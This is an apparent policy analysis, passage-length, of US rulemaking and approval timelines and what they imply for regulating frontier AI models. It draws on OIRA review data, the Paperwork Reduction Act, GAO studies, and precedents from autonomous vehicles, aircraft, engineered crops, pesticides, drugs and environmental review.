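The commission's rule on its fees for 2026 took only 119 days to go through two reviews and a comment period. OIRA received the proposal on February 5 and cleared the final version on June 4. The commission revises its fees every year, so its staff knew what to write. A more substantial rule, on nuclear security, is taking longer. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's list of pending reviews, shows that OIRA received that proposal on May 18 and received the rule again, presumably in its final form, on November 25. If OIRA takes 23 days again, the process will have lasted about seven months, nearly as long as in Mark and Scher's calendar.

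Until February 2025, Congress could have avoided these reviews by making the AI agency independent of the president's cabinet departments, as the nuclear commission is. President Trump then ordered independent agencies to submit their rules too. He had also ordered agencies to eliminate ten regulations for every new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). A new AI agency would have no old regulations to eliminate, so it would need an exemption.

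The White House can speed up its reviews of rules. OIRA normally has 90 days and can extend that once by 30, as JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation* explains, but in October 2025 it set limits of 28 days for most deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, worried that this would reduce analytical rigour and accountability. For AI, the shorter limits would also make it faster to remove safety tests than to add them, since an agency could expect an answer in four weeks on dropping a test but might wait four months on adding one.

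### The paperwork clock

Mark and Scher add a separate delay for the budget office to approve standard questions under the Paperwork Reduction Act. They write that approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 because their total leaves out the budget office's 60-day review. Before that review, they allow 60 days to approve a notice, 4 to publish it, 60 for comments, 64 to approve and publish a second notice, and 20 to prepare and submit the request.

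Neither total is a good estimate of how much the Act would delay a rule. The list comes from a 2011 guide by the Office of Personnel Management, and the 120 days for approving notices appear to come from that office's internal procedure. Most agencies expect the process to take six to nine months, according to the government's guide, *PRA approval process*. The law requires at least three months of public comment in most cases, but agencies can prepare the rest of the request during that time.

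When questions are part of a proposed rule, the regulations in eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995) would let the AI agency invite comments on them along with the rest of its proposal, without a separate round. The agency would have to send the questions to the budget office by the day the proposal appeared. The budget office would then have 60 days to comment, the same 60 days the public has in the calendar above. If the budget office had not approved the questions by the time the agency published the final rule, it could take another 60 days. That period would end on April 22, 2027, the earliest date the rule could take effect, so the paperwork review need not delay the rule.

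Questions in a general rule would not be exempt even if there were fewer than ten frontier developers to regulate. Questions asked outside a general rule probably would not be exempt either, because the regulations presume that anything sent to most of an industry reaches at least ten people.

The exceptions are more useful. Without paperwork approval, the agency can send a request to a single developer, ask unscripted follow-up questions about answers it has already received, and record what its own staff observe. For example, if a government tester runs Heron and sees it write attack code for a water plant, the agency can use what the tester found. The agency does need approval to ask every developer the same new questions, but it can request emergency processing if the normal wait is likely to harm the public.

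### How long agencies have actually taken

Mark and Scher's timeline starts with a finished draft, but *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, tracked 16 rules from the agency's decision to start work until publication. This took just over four years on average. GAO chose the rules at random from significant ones that four agencies had completed between January 2006 and May 2008.

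The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules took just over one year on average, the Transportation Department's just over three, the Environmental Protection Agency's five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration's seven. A securities rule on online forums for shareholders took eight months, and a drug-labelling rule took nearly 14 years. The auditors caution that the sample does not represent all agencies or rules, and the agencies estimated the starting dates themselves.

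According to the auditors' figures, the rules spent an average of about 2.6 years in preparation before the agency published a proposal and about 1.6 years between the proposal and the final rule. Public comment, the agency's replies and the White House's review of the final rule all fall in the second period. An AI agency that skipped public comment would therefore still face most of the delay, unless agencies prepare for so long partly because they expect to have to answer critics.

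The Transportation Department's rule on human space flight, which was then a very new business, is probably the rule in the sample most like an AI safety standard. It took just under two years, and about half of that time passed before the proposal.

A later dataset from the advocacy group Public Citizen gives a shorter average. According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), economically significant rules took about two and a half years, and the Environmental Protection Agency's took almost four. Public Citizen counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda, so these figures exclude any earlier work. Rules that began with an advance notice, which invites comments before the agency proposes a rule, took more than four years, perhaps because agencies use advance notices for their most difficult rules.

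At Public Citizen's average, a rule that went on the agenda in June 2026 would be finished at the end of 2028.

### Whether procedure is to blame

Many scholars think rulemaking has "ossified", meaning procedural requirements have made it slow and expensive. McGarity, an early proponent of this view, argued that agencies were responding by setting policy in other ways, according to the Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification*. If procedural requirements are the cause of delay, exempting an AI agency from them should make it much faster.

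Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the idea and found little support for it. Their paper, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covers every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006, when agencies issued many rules fairly quickly. Rules subject to more procedural constraints even seemed to move faster, although this effect weakened and might have reversed as proposals got older. That does not show that procedure saves time, since agencies may put more staff on the rules that attract the most scrutiny.

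Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, again found fairly weak evidence that ossification was a serious or widespread problem between 1950 and 1990. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a similar result from an older study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules, in which Kerwin and Furlong found barely any connection between White House review and how long a rule took.

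Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected to the Yackees' data, to the periods they compared, and to the lack of any standard for how slow is too slow. He suggested judging this by whether agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets, which they rarely do, and by the opinion of people who know each agency's work, many of whom consider ossification a serious problem. The deadlines are the better measure, although Congress sometimes sets dates that no agency could meet. Expert opinion is less convincing here because the Yackees were testing whether the experts were right.

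The Yackees' count of finished rules also leaves out the rules that agencies never attempted, which is where McGarity expected to find the damage. The federal AI framework of 2026 may be an example, since officials put it in a seven-page document and withheld it instead of proposing a rule. But they may have cared more about secrecy than speed.

The Trump administration agrees with Pierce. In October 2025, OIRA gave ossification as a reason for its shorter reviews, according to Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*. But scholars had rarely tested the ossification claim, according to Yackee and Yackee's *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2024).

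The Yackees' findings suggest that procedure has not slowed agencies much. That is limited reassurance for AI, because an agency that is quick by government standards can still take a year to make a rule, while OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less than five months.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department has already tried to regulate frontier developers through notice and comment. On September 9, 2024, it proposed that companies building the most powerful models and computing clusters report to the government on their development work, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) mentions a pilot survey earlier that year. The proposed rule would have let the department collect information but not stop a release.

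President Biden signed an executive order on October 30, 2023, and the department took more than ten months to publish a proposal to carry it out. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, 133 days after the proposal. Under Mark and Scher's timeline, 60 days of comment and 90 days of White House review would have lasted until February 6.

The proposal apparently never became a rule. In September 2025, Mark and Scher described the revoked order as the only comprehensive federal regulation of AI capabilities up to that point.

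Without a comment period, the department might have finished the rule before the change of president, but it had already spent more than twice the remaining time preparing the proposal. Finishing would have mattered because the new administration could revoke an executive order in a day but would generally have needed another round of public comment to repeal a final rule.

### Ways to go faster

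**Statutory deadlines.** Officials told GAO's auditors that rules with legal deadlines may move faster while other rules wait. Pierce reports that agencies still miss most of those deadlines. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reports that in late 2025 agencies were also behind the president's own schedule, set out in his administration's first regulatory agenda. A deadline can speed up a rule even if the agency misses it, but the statute also has to settle what happens until the rule is issued, as the FRONTIER Act's time limits show.

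**Automatic expiry.** Congress could make each AI safety test lapse after a set time unless the agency renewed it. In 2025 the federal energy regulator issued a similar rule for 53 of its regulations, each of which would lapse after a year unless the regulator decided to keep it. Expiry prevents obsolete tests from staying in force, but it does not produce new ones. If the AI agency's test expired after 365 days and the notice-and-comment process took 240, the agency would have 125 days to notice the problem, do the research and draft a replacement. If it was late, no test would be in force. Expiry would be safer if the old test stayed in force until the agency replaced it, and if the agency had to report publicly on any delay.

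An agency could update its tests without writing a new rule. For example, the rule could require developers to show that a model gives no serious help with attacks on water systems, and leave the choice of tests to agency guidance. The public would comment on the requirement, and staff could change the tests as models improved. But if the guidance became binding in practice, a developer could argue that it was really a rule and needed public comment. OIRA can also review significant guidance.

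The Paperwork Reduction Act could remove much of the remaining advantage of guidelines. It covers standard questions in guidelines as well as in rules, and the agency would have to go through the separate approval process for any questions that aren't part of a proposed rule. That process takes six to nine months, which could be as long as the 240-day rulemaking the agency was trying to avoid. The agency could instead run new tests itself, which needs no approval, or Congress could exempt AI safety tests from the Act. An exemption would save a lot of time and still let the public comment on the general standard.

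The Trump administration hoped that AI could shorten the preparation of rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a leaked slide deck from July 2025 in which the Department of Government Efficiency imagined agencies using AI to analyse more than 200,000 regulations and eliminating half of them by January 2026.

The number of rules issued in 2025 gives no sign of anything on that scale. Repealing a regulation usually takes another rule, and agencies issued 2,441 rules of all kinds in 2025, down from 3,248 in 2024. These totals are only a rough guide, because one rule can repeal many regulations and the administration wanted fewer new regulations.

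Models have improved greatly since then, and an AI agency could use them to summarise research, draft explanations and sort comments. People would still have to do some of the preparation. The Environmental Protection Agency spent more than $13 million on expert panels, public meetings, travel and analysis for one group of seven drinking-water rules, according to GAO. An agency also has to defend its reasoning in court, where a rule that relied on false evidence generated by a model would probably fail. Even if AI cut the drafting to a week, the 240 days of review and comment would remain.

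### One delay or many

The 240-day calendar is for writing a standard. If the agency instead treated Heron's approval as a licence and took comments on Heron alone, both White House reviews would disappear, because OIRA reviews rules and guidance, not individual licences. If the agency took comments for 60 days and needed 30 more to answer them, Heron would wait 90 days.

The next model would also wait 90 days. If this wait had applied to OpenAI in 2026, GPT-5.6 would have gone on general sale in early October instead of July, and GPT-6.2 would arrive as late as mid-February 2027. The company could prepare several applications at once, but each model would still reach customers three months later.

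Writing a standard need not delay any model's release. The agency can take comments while developers are still training their models, and the law can let developers release models until the standard is ready. People would then use those models without the standard's protection. If Congress instead banned all releases until the standard existed, a slow rulemaking would halt releases across the industry, possibly for years. Supporters of comment on general rules therefore need to say which approach they want.

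The agency may also have to rewrite the standard repeatedly. Suppose a safety test works for 12 months before new models make it outdated, and the agency only then starts on a replacement. If the replacement takes 8 months, the test will be outdated for 8 of every 20 months, or 40% of the time. If it takes about four years, GAO's average, the figure rises to 80%. If the agency could revise its test as fast as the nuclear commission revises its fees, the figure would fall to about 25%, and starting each revision early could reduce it further.

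### Evidence that would settle the dispute

These percentages depend on a guess about how long a safety test stays useful. Researchers could measure this by running tests from 2024 and 2025 on current models and counting the dangerous abilities each test misses. If most tests still worked after three years, an agency that planned ahead could keep up through ordinary rulemaking. If they failed within six months, the agency would be behind much of the time even with the fastest rulemaking, and it would have to change the tests without a new rule.

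A better dataset on rulemaking would record when an agency first identified a problem, when it finished its draft, and how long each later step took. It would include rules that agencies abandoned, since the Yackees and their critics disagree partly about what can be learned from finished rules. It should also record how often an agency had to correct a rule it had issued without comment, because those corrections may use up the time saved by skipping comment.

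Two recent changes could help researchers separate the effect of procedure on rulemaking time from other causes. OIRA's 28-day limit applies to most deregulatory actions but not to other rules, so researchers can check whether faster reviews lead to faster rules or only move the delay to an earlier stage. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services ended its long-standing practice of voluntarily taking comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts. Researchers could compare how long those rules took before and after the change, using the department's other rules as a control. If the department now finishes them in half the time, Mark and Scher will have a much stronger case for exempting AI approvals, but if they take about as long as before, Congress should look for ways to shorten drafting and White House review instead.

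## Public comment on individual products in other technologies

Several American agencies already take public comments on individual products before deciding whether to allow them. Their decisions on driverless vehicles, new aircraft, engineered crops and pesticides are the closest precedents for taking comments on Heron itself. The comment period was usually a small part of the wait for a decision. More than once, commenters described the problem that later caused trouble, but their warnings often changed little.

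### Vehicles without human controls

Carmakers in the United States don't normally need approval for a new model. They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts later if the vehicle is defective. But some standards assume a human driver. A vehicle with no mirrors or brake pedal can't meet them, so its maker must ask NHTSA for an exemption.

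The law requires NHTSA to publish notice of the application and let the public comment. It can then exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year, on terms it considers appropriate, if the exemption is in the public interest and one of four legal grounds applies. The usual ground for driverless vehicles is that the exempt vehicle would be at least as safe overall as one that met the standards.

Nuro, which makes small delivery robots that drive on public roads, applied to NHTSA for an exemption on October 23, 2018. Its R2X had no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Nuro wanted to leave out the mirrors and standard windshield and to keep the backup camera running all the time. NHTSA published the application in March 2019 with 39 questions, and allowed 60 days for comments instead of the normal 30 because the vehicle was so unusual. The agency received 24 comments, including from carmakers, safety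 groups and the police chief of Scottsdale, Arizona, and granted the exemption on February 11, 2020.

Safety groups complained that Nuro's application revealed too little about how well the R2X could drive. NHTSA replied in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) that driving ability did not affect the safety findings it had to make. It had to compare an R2X without mirrors to one with mirrors, and both would use the same software. No federal standard covered how well that software drove. Within two months of applying, Nuro had put a very similar vehicle with mirrors on the road without needing an exemption.

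The public could therefore comment on the whole product, but the legal test covered only a few of its parts. An AI statute could repeat this mistake by requiring the agency to approve Heron whenever the developer had followed its own safety framework. A comment about a danger missing from the framework would then be irrelevant.

Comments affected the conditions NHTSA attached to Nuro's exemption. Some safety advocates and state vehicle officials wanted Nuro to report for as long as the vehicles were in use, because the software would keep changing. Nuro wanted narrower reports, and a carmakers' association wanted reporting to end with the two-year exemption. NHTSA required Nuro to report crashes promptly and operations regularly for the vehicles' whole working life.

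NHTSA never decided on the exemption that General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise requested on February 17, 2022, for the Origin, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2022), NHTSA opened the request for public comment that July. It then extended the deadline after five requests for more time. In July 2024, 29 months after applying, GM shelved the Origin in favor of a new version of the Chevrolet Bolt, which needed no exemption, as The Star's *GM slams brakes on self-driving vehicle without steering wheel* (2024) reported. A GM spokesperson quoted by Carrier Management (2024) mentioned both an "uncertain path to regulatory compliance" and lower costs. Cruise was also under several investigations by then, so regulatory delay was only part of the reason.

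The most useful comments on the Origin came from San Francisco, where driverless Cruise cars with ordinary controls were already in use. In September 2022 the city told NHTSA about 48 incidents, mostly cars that had stopped in traffic lanes. By August 2023 the City and County of San Francisco (2023) had counted 431. The fire department had filed more than 43 reports of Cruise cars getting in the way of its crews, sometimes by blocking fire trucks or driving over hoses. In March 2023, GM and Cruise told NHTSA that no large cluster of cars had stalled since June 2022. Five months later, ten Cruise cars stalled in one neighbourhood in one night. The city argued that crash statistics would miss hazards like these and asked NHTSA to collect data on them.

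Almost three years later, on July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator warned developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo, Cruise's former rival, as the main target. San Francisco had been right about the problem because it had watched similar cars on its own streets. It would have had much less to contribute if Cruise had been new to the city. Commenters on Heron could likewise draw on experience with the developer's previous model, but they would have no experience with anything Heron was the first to do.

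### The streamlined process and Zoox

In June 2025, NHTSA acknowledged that people had "rightly criticized" the exemption process for taking years. In a letter to manufacturers, NHTSA (2025) gave two main causes: staff had to repeatedly ask applicants for more information, and they struggled to write fixed conditions for software that would keep changing. The agency did not blame public comment. It promised clearer instructions, as well as conditions that it could change by letter, and expected to decide most applications within months.

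Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, applied for a temporary exemption on August 22, 2025. NHTSA announced that it would take comments only when it had enough information to consider the application. It opened a 30-day comment period on March 11, 2026, and received 120 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, cautioned against approval, while the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, supported it. NHTSA granted the exemption on July 31.

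Zoox waited 343 days for NHTSA's decision. The agency spent 201 days on the application before asking for comments, 30 on the comment period and 112 reaching a decision afterwards. Nuro waited 476 days, with 147 before the comment period, 60 during it and 269 after it. Public comment accounted for at most 142 of Zoox's days and 329 of Nuro's. These limits assume that officials spent all the time after the comment period answering comments, though NHTSA must have used part of Nuro's 329 days for its own safety analysis.

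A demonstration exemption, which involves no public comment, was much faster. Zoox requested one on June 5, 2025 and had it by August. But that exemption did not let the company charge for rides, so NHTSA also had an easier decision to make.

NHTSA asked for public comment on possible conditions for the Zoox exemption in March, but it publishes later changes without taking comments first. It issues an "operational authorization", which it can expand as the software improves. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, the main conditions are that Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software releases, send monthly reports and keep trained remote staff available at all times. NHTSA can suspend the authorization, and can order every vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

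Sidley reports that NHTSA is revising all eight standards that Zoox could not meet. Once NHTSA finishes, a similar vehicle may need no exemption, and so no comment period of its own. The agency would then take comment on general rules instead of on each product, having used the first few products to learn what the rules should be.

### Aircraft with new features

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new aircraft design without taking public comment on the decision. But when a design has a feature that existing safety standards don't cover, the FAA writes standards for that design alone, called "special conditions," and usually takes comments on them. Special conditions are rules of particular applicability, the same legal form as a regulation written only for Heron.

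The FAA takes comments on special conditions under its own regulations, even though it believes the APA does not require it to. It can skip this step if the public has already had a chance to comment on substantially identical conditions, or if waiting for comments would significantly delay the aircraft's approval.

Joby, a California company developing an electric air taxi that takes off vertically, applied for certification in November 2018. The public could comment only four years later, in November 2022, when the FAA published proposed safety criteria for the aircraft. Part of that delay came from the FAA's decision in 2022 to treat such aircraft as a special class instead of as small aeroplanes with extra conditions. The FAA allowed 30 days for comments and issued the final criteria in March 2024. Joby still had to prove that its aircraft met the criteria, and the public had no formal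 say in that step.

In 2007 the FAA proposed special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. The Air Line Pilots Association warned about battery fires and asked that the crew have a way to put them out, but the FAA did not require one. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston, and another failed on a flight in Japan. The FAA then grounded the U.S. 787 fleet. The pilots had correctly identified the danger, but not the defect inside the batteries. Boeing eventually enclosed each battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft, which was not the solution the pilots had proposed.

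### Engineered alfalfa

In April 2004, Monsanto and a partner asked the Department of Agriculture to stop regulating an alfalfa they had engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup. The department's regulations required a 60-day comment period and set a target of 180 days for a decision, but the department took 14 months. Most of the 663 comments opposed the request. Organic and conventional growers worried that bees would carry the engineered gene into their fields and that weeds would become resistant to Roundup. The department approved the alfalfa without restrictions in June 2005.

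Growers and environmental groups sued. In 2007 a federal judge in California ruled that the department should have prepared a full environmental study of those risks. He set the approval aside and banned almost all new planting until the study was finished. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the ban went too far because it stopped the department from considering a partial approval in the meantime. The original approval remained void because Monsanto had not asked the Court to restore it.

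The department received more than 200,000 comments on a draft of the study. It published the final version in December 2010 and approved the alfalfa again, without restrictions, in January 2011. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2013.

The first comment period lasted two months, while the lawsuit and the study kept new seed off the market for almost four years. The growers had already raised the issue that decided the case in 2007. They got a much more thorough study, but not the restrictions they wanted. The ruling also came too late to undo the release completely, because farmers had already planted the alfalfa. The judge let them keep growing and selling it under conditions meant to limit its spread.

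### Dicamba

Dicamba is a weedkiller that can evaporate after spraying and damage crops on neighbouring farms. Federal pesticide law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish any application for a new active ingredient or a changed use and take comments on it for 30 days.

In June 2020 an appeals court set aside the EPA's approval of three dicamba products for spraying over soybeans and cotton, finding that the agency had understated the risks. In October the EPA approved dicamba for the same purpose again without first taking public comments. A federal judge in Arizona set aside that decision in February 2024. The judge reasoned that spraying dicamba over growing crops counted as a new use once the first approval was void, so the EPA had to let the public comment. The people it had left out included farmers whose crops were damaged by drifting dicamba.

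The EPA let farmers use up existing stocks of dicamba in 2024. It then took comments on new applications but did not approve dicamba again until February 2026, so farmers had no legal supply for the 2025 season. The manufacturers lost a full season of sales because the EPA had skipped a 30-day comment period.

But they had already sold the products for the 2021, 2022 and 2023 seasons under an approval that a court later found unlawful. If a court took as long to rule on Heron, the developer might have replaced the model several times by then. A right to comment does little for the public if an agency can ignore it and lose in court three years later. Congress would need to require faster judicial review or prevent approvals from taking effect until the agency has taken comments.

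### California's robotaxi vote

In December 2022, Cruise and Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The commission took written comments, including objections from the city, and postponed its vote twice. On August 10, 2023, after more than six hours of public testimony, it approved both requests by three votes to one.

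On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis* reports that she was seriously injured. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing safety and accusing the company of withholding information about the crash.

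In its August comments to NHTSA, San Francisco warned that the stops Cruise's cars made to reduce risk after a problem were often hazardous themselves. The October injury happened during such a stop. None of the city's main complaints had been about pedestrians trapped under cars, and the city thought it was too early to compare robotaxi crash rates with those of human drivers. But an engineer who took the warning about stops seriously might have tested what the software did after a collision.

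The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permit 22 days after the crash. It took no public comments first because it was not changing a rule. Waymo, whose cars had not been involved, kept operating. Both facts support treating Heron's approval as a licence, even if the agency takes public comments before granting it.

### Drugs: expert review without general comment

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes no general public comment on individual new drugs. The manufacturer submits its trial data in confidence, and agency staff review them. For most drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90% of urgent ones within six. Acceptance takes another 60 days, so a standard application takes about a year from submission, slightly longer than Zoox waited with a comment period.

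Before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must either consult a committee of outside experts or explain why it did not. It publishes briefing documents shortly before the committee meets, and members of the public can speak at the meeting. This lets outsiders challenge the evidence without adding a separate comment period to every review.

The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. In November 2020 a committee strongly rejected the evidence for Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. The FDA approved it the following June, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The committee's public vote still gave doctors and insurers good reason to doubt the drug.

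An AI agency could use a similar committee, with members cleared to see the dangerous parts of Heron's test results, which the agency would have to remove from a public file. But the agency would choose the members, and might not think to include the utility manager who knows how long repairs take.

### How the cases compare

The table leaves out the 787, because the FAA was setting conditions for one part of an aircraft.

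| Product | Source of the right to comment | Application to decision | Public comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro R2X | Vehicle safety statute | October 2018 to February 2020 | 60 days, 24 comments | Granted, with reporting for the vehicles' working life |
| Cruise Origin | Vehicle safety statute | February 2022, never decided | 30 days, then extended | GM shelved it in July 2024 |
| Zoox robotaxi | Vehicle safety statute | August 2025 to July 2026 | 30 days, 120 comments | Granted, with conditions NHTSA can change |
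| Joby air taxi | FAA regulations | November 2018 to March 2024, for the criteria only | 30 days | Criteria issued, certification separate |
| Roundup-resistant alfalfa | Agriculture Department regulations | April 2004 to June 2005 | 60 days, 663 comments | Set aside in 2007, approved again in 2011 |
| Dicamba | Pesticide statute | Approved October 2020, within five months of the earlier ruling | None | Set aside in 2024, approved again in 2026 |
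| Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco | State procedure | December 2022 to August 2023 | Written comments and a public meeting | Approved, Cruise suspended in October 2023 |

Commenters identified the alfalfa, 787 and emergency-vehicle problems in advance. Comments are probably less reliable than these cases make them look, because people remember the warnings that came true. Nobody has counted how many comments predicted disasters that never happened, and an official reading the 2007 battery file could not have known which warning to take seriously.

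The commenters who were right mostly had direct experience. Pilots knew what a fire in flight would mean, growers knew how far bees travel, and San Francisco had hundreds of incident reports. The people best placed to comment on Heron would be those who had used it or something close to it. A staged release could let a limited number of customers use Heron first, with a cap like NHTSA's limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. The agency could then take comments before general sale.

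The long waits came before the public saw anything, as with Joby, or after a court found a mistake, as with alfalfa, so comment was also not the main source of delay. Even so, 142 days passed between the opening of comments on Zoox and the decision, and an AI developer could have a newer model ready in that time.

### Models that change and models that spread

Zoox's adjustable conditions suit a model sold online. The agency could take comments before it first approved Heron, then handle later versions by published letter. It would still have to decide when a new version differed enough that the public should comment again.

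Drug law offers a possible method for deciding which updates to an AI model need approval. A manufacturer needs approval before making a major change to an approved drug, can make some moderate changes after giving notice, and reports minor ones once a year. Under a similar rule, Heron's developer might list a faster version with the same abilities in an annual report, but need approval, after public comment, for a version that could work unsupervised for weeks.

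Sorting changes this way would be harder for AI. A drug company knows when it has changed an ingredient, but an AI developer may make a small change in training and discover a new ability only when it tests the model, or after customers start using it. The agency would therefore need to sort new versions by their test results as well as by what the developer meant to change.

Repeated comment would also become tedious. An exception like the FAA's for substantially identical special conditions would help, since the agency could skip comment when a new version raised only questions the public had already addressed.

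None of these methods works for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are published. The alfalfa similarly remained in farmers' fields after the court set its approval aside. Any comment period for open weights therefore has to come before release.

### Testing whether comment is worth the wait

Researchers could start with every vehicle exemption application and a random sample of FAA special conditions. They would give the comments on each one to engineers who did not know what happened later, and ask them to list the distinct safety warnings. The researchers would then count how many warnings came true, how many were false alarms, and how many led the agency to change its decision. Including products that caused no trouble would correct for the bias toward memorable cases.

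Researchers could also compare how often the FAA had to correct special conditions it issued with and without taking comments first. This comparison would need care because the FAA tends to skip comment when it already understands the technology.

The best evidence would come from trying public comment on AI releases. For their next ten releases, developers could publish their safety reports, with dangerous details removed, and take comments for 30 days while they finished testing. Before reading the comments, government testers would record every problem they and the developer had already found. After six months of public use, researchers would check which problems were real.

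A month of comment would be easy to justify if commenters found, in even two of the ten releases, a serious problem that both sets of testers had missed. If commenters found none but early customers found several, the agency should put its effort into limited releases instead.

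## What environmental review delays show

The ruling that kept engineered alfalfa off the market came under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Agencies have worked under the Act since 1970, and it is notorious for delays, but researchers still disagree about what causes them. If public comment and written explanations cause the delays, an approval process for Heron would have them too. If agencies are slow because they lack staff, Congress could avoid the delays by funding more staff.

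### From exclusion to lawsuit

The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) explains that the depth of a review depends on how much harm the agency expects. A categorical exclusion covers kinds of action that rarely do damage, such as routine building repairs, and takes days or weeks. For a larger project, the agency writes an environmental assessment if it expects no significant effect or is unsure whether there will be one. If it foresees a significant effect, it must write an environmental impact statement (EIS).

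For an EIS, the agency first publishes a notice of intent and asks the public what it should study. It then publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, including not building it. The public comments on the draft, traditionally for at least 45 days. The agency responds to the comments in the final EIS, then announces its choice in a record of decision. Opponents can then sue, usually arguing that the agency overlooked an effect or should have done a fuller study. The alfalfa growers won because the Agriculture Department had prepared only an environmental assessment.

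NEPA does not dictate the agency's decision. Completing a review neither grants nor denies a permit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, because other laws generally govern permits. NEPA itself allows an agency to find that a dam will wipe out a fishery and still approve the dam.

An AI statute could work the same way, requiring the agency to publish a study of Heron's dangers and answer the comments but leaving it free to approve the model. A stricter law would also require Heron to meet a safety standard. NEPA's history is therefore evidence about the time and work needed to study and explain a decision, apart from any needed to meet a standard.

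### How long reviews take

The best-known figure in the debate is an average of 4.5 years, from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020). The council (CEQ), a White House office that oversees NEPA, measured how long 1,276 EISs took from the notice of intent to the record of decision. Some very slow reviews raised the average, and the median was 3.5 years. More than half of the time passed before agencies published a draft. A 45-day comment period is less than 3% of 4.5 years, although agencies also need time to answer the comments.

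Environmental impact statements (EISs) are also long. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2017)* (2019) reports that final EISs averaged more than 650 pages, excluding appendices. The R Street Institute (2021) found that the median length peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019.

Reviews have since become faster. The median for final EISs issued in 2024 was 2.2 years, 28% less than in 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The median was about 2.8 years in 2010 and 3.1 in 2020. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.5 years because they are medians and stop at the final EIS instead of the record of decision.

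Only roughly 1% of NEPA reviews require an environmental impact statement, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). The multi-year waits therefore affect a small group of large or contested projects. Under a similar process for AI, a frontier model would probably belong in the equivalent group.

### How often opponents sue

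The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022, about 39 a year. Agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal. The institute, which favours faster permitting, concluded that lawsuits seldom change reviews.

Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* objected that appeals are only the second stage of litigation. Most cases start in a district court, and many end there, so a sample of appeals leaves out the shorter disputes. The Breakthrough Institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, added district courts and covered more than 1,400 cases. The median infrastructure project in this larger sample spent 19 months in legal proceedings. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) credited the institute with admitting the limits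 of its data but complained that its policy recommendations ignored them.

A lawsuit can also last longer than the delay it causes. Developers can often keep building during the case, since courts grant injunctions less often than other remedies. But lenders may not want to finance a project that a judge could stop.

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, by Ruple and Race, reviewed 1,499 court opinions and found that opponents had challenged only one in 450 NEPA decisions. Yet Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) cites figures from Resources for the Future showing that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed an environmental impact statement ended up in court. Both findings can be right, because the first includes a huge number of minor decisions that nobody would bother to challenge. The higher rates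 are the better guide for an agency that approves a handful of famous AI models each year.

### The dispute over cause

Critics of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) blame its delays on the threat of lawsuits. A judge who finds a gap in an environmental impact statement can void the permit, so officials study and document every effect an opponent might mention. The extra work takes time even if nobody sues. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* adds that developers cannot predict whether a lawsuit will come, how long it will last or whether they will have to stop building. This uncertainty raises the cost of borrowing and discourages some projects before anyone proposes them.

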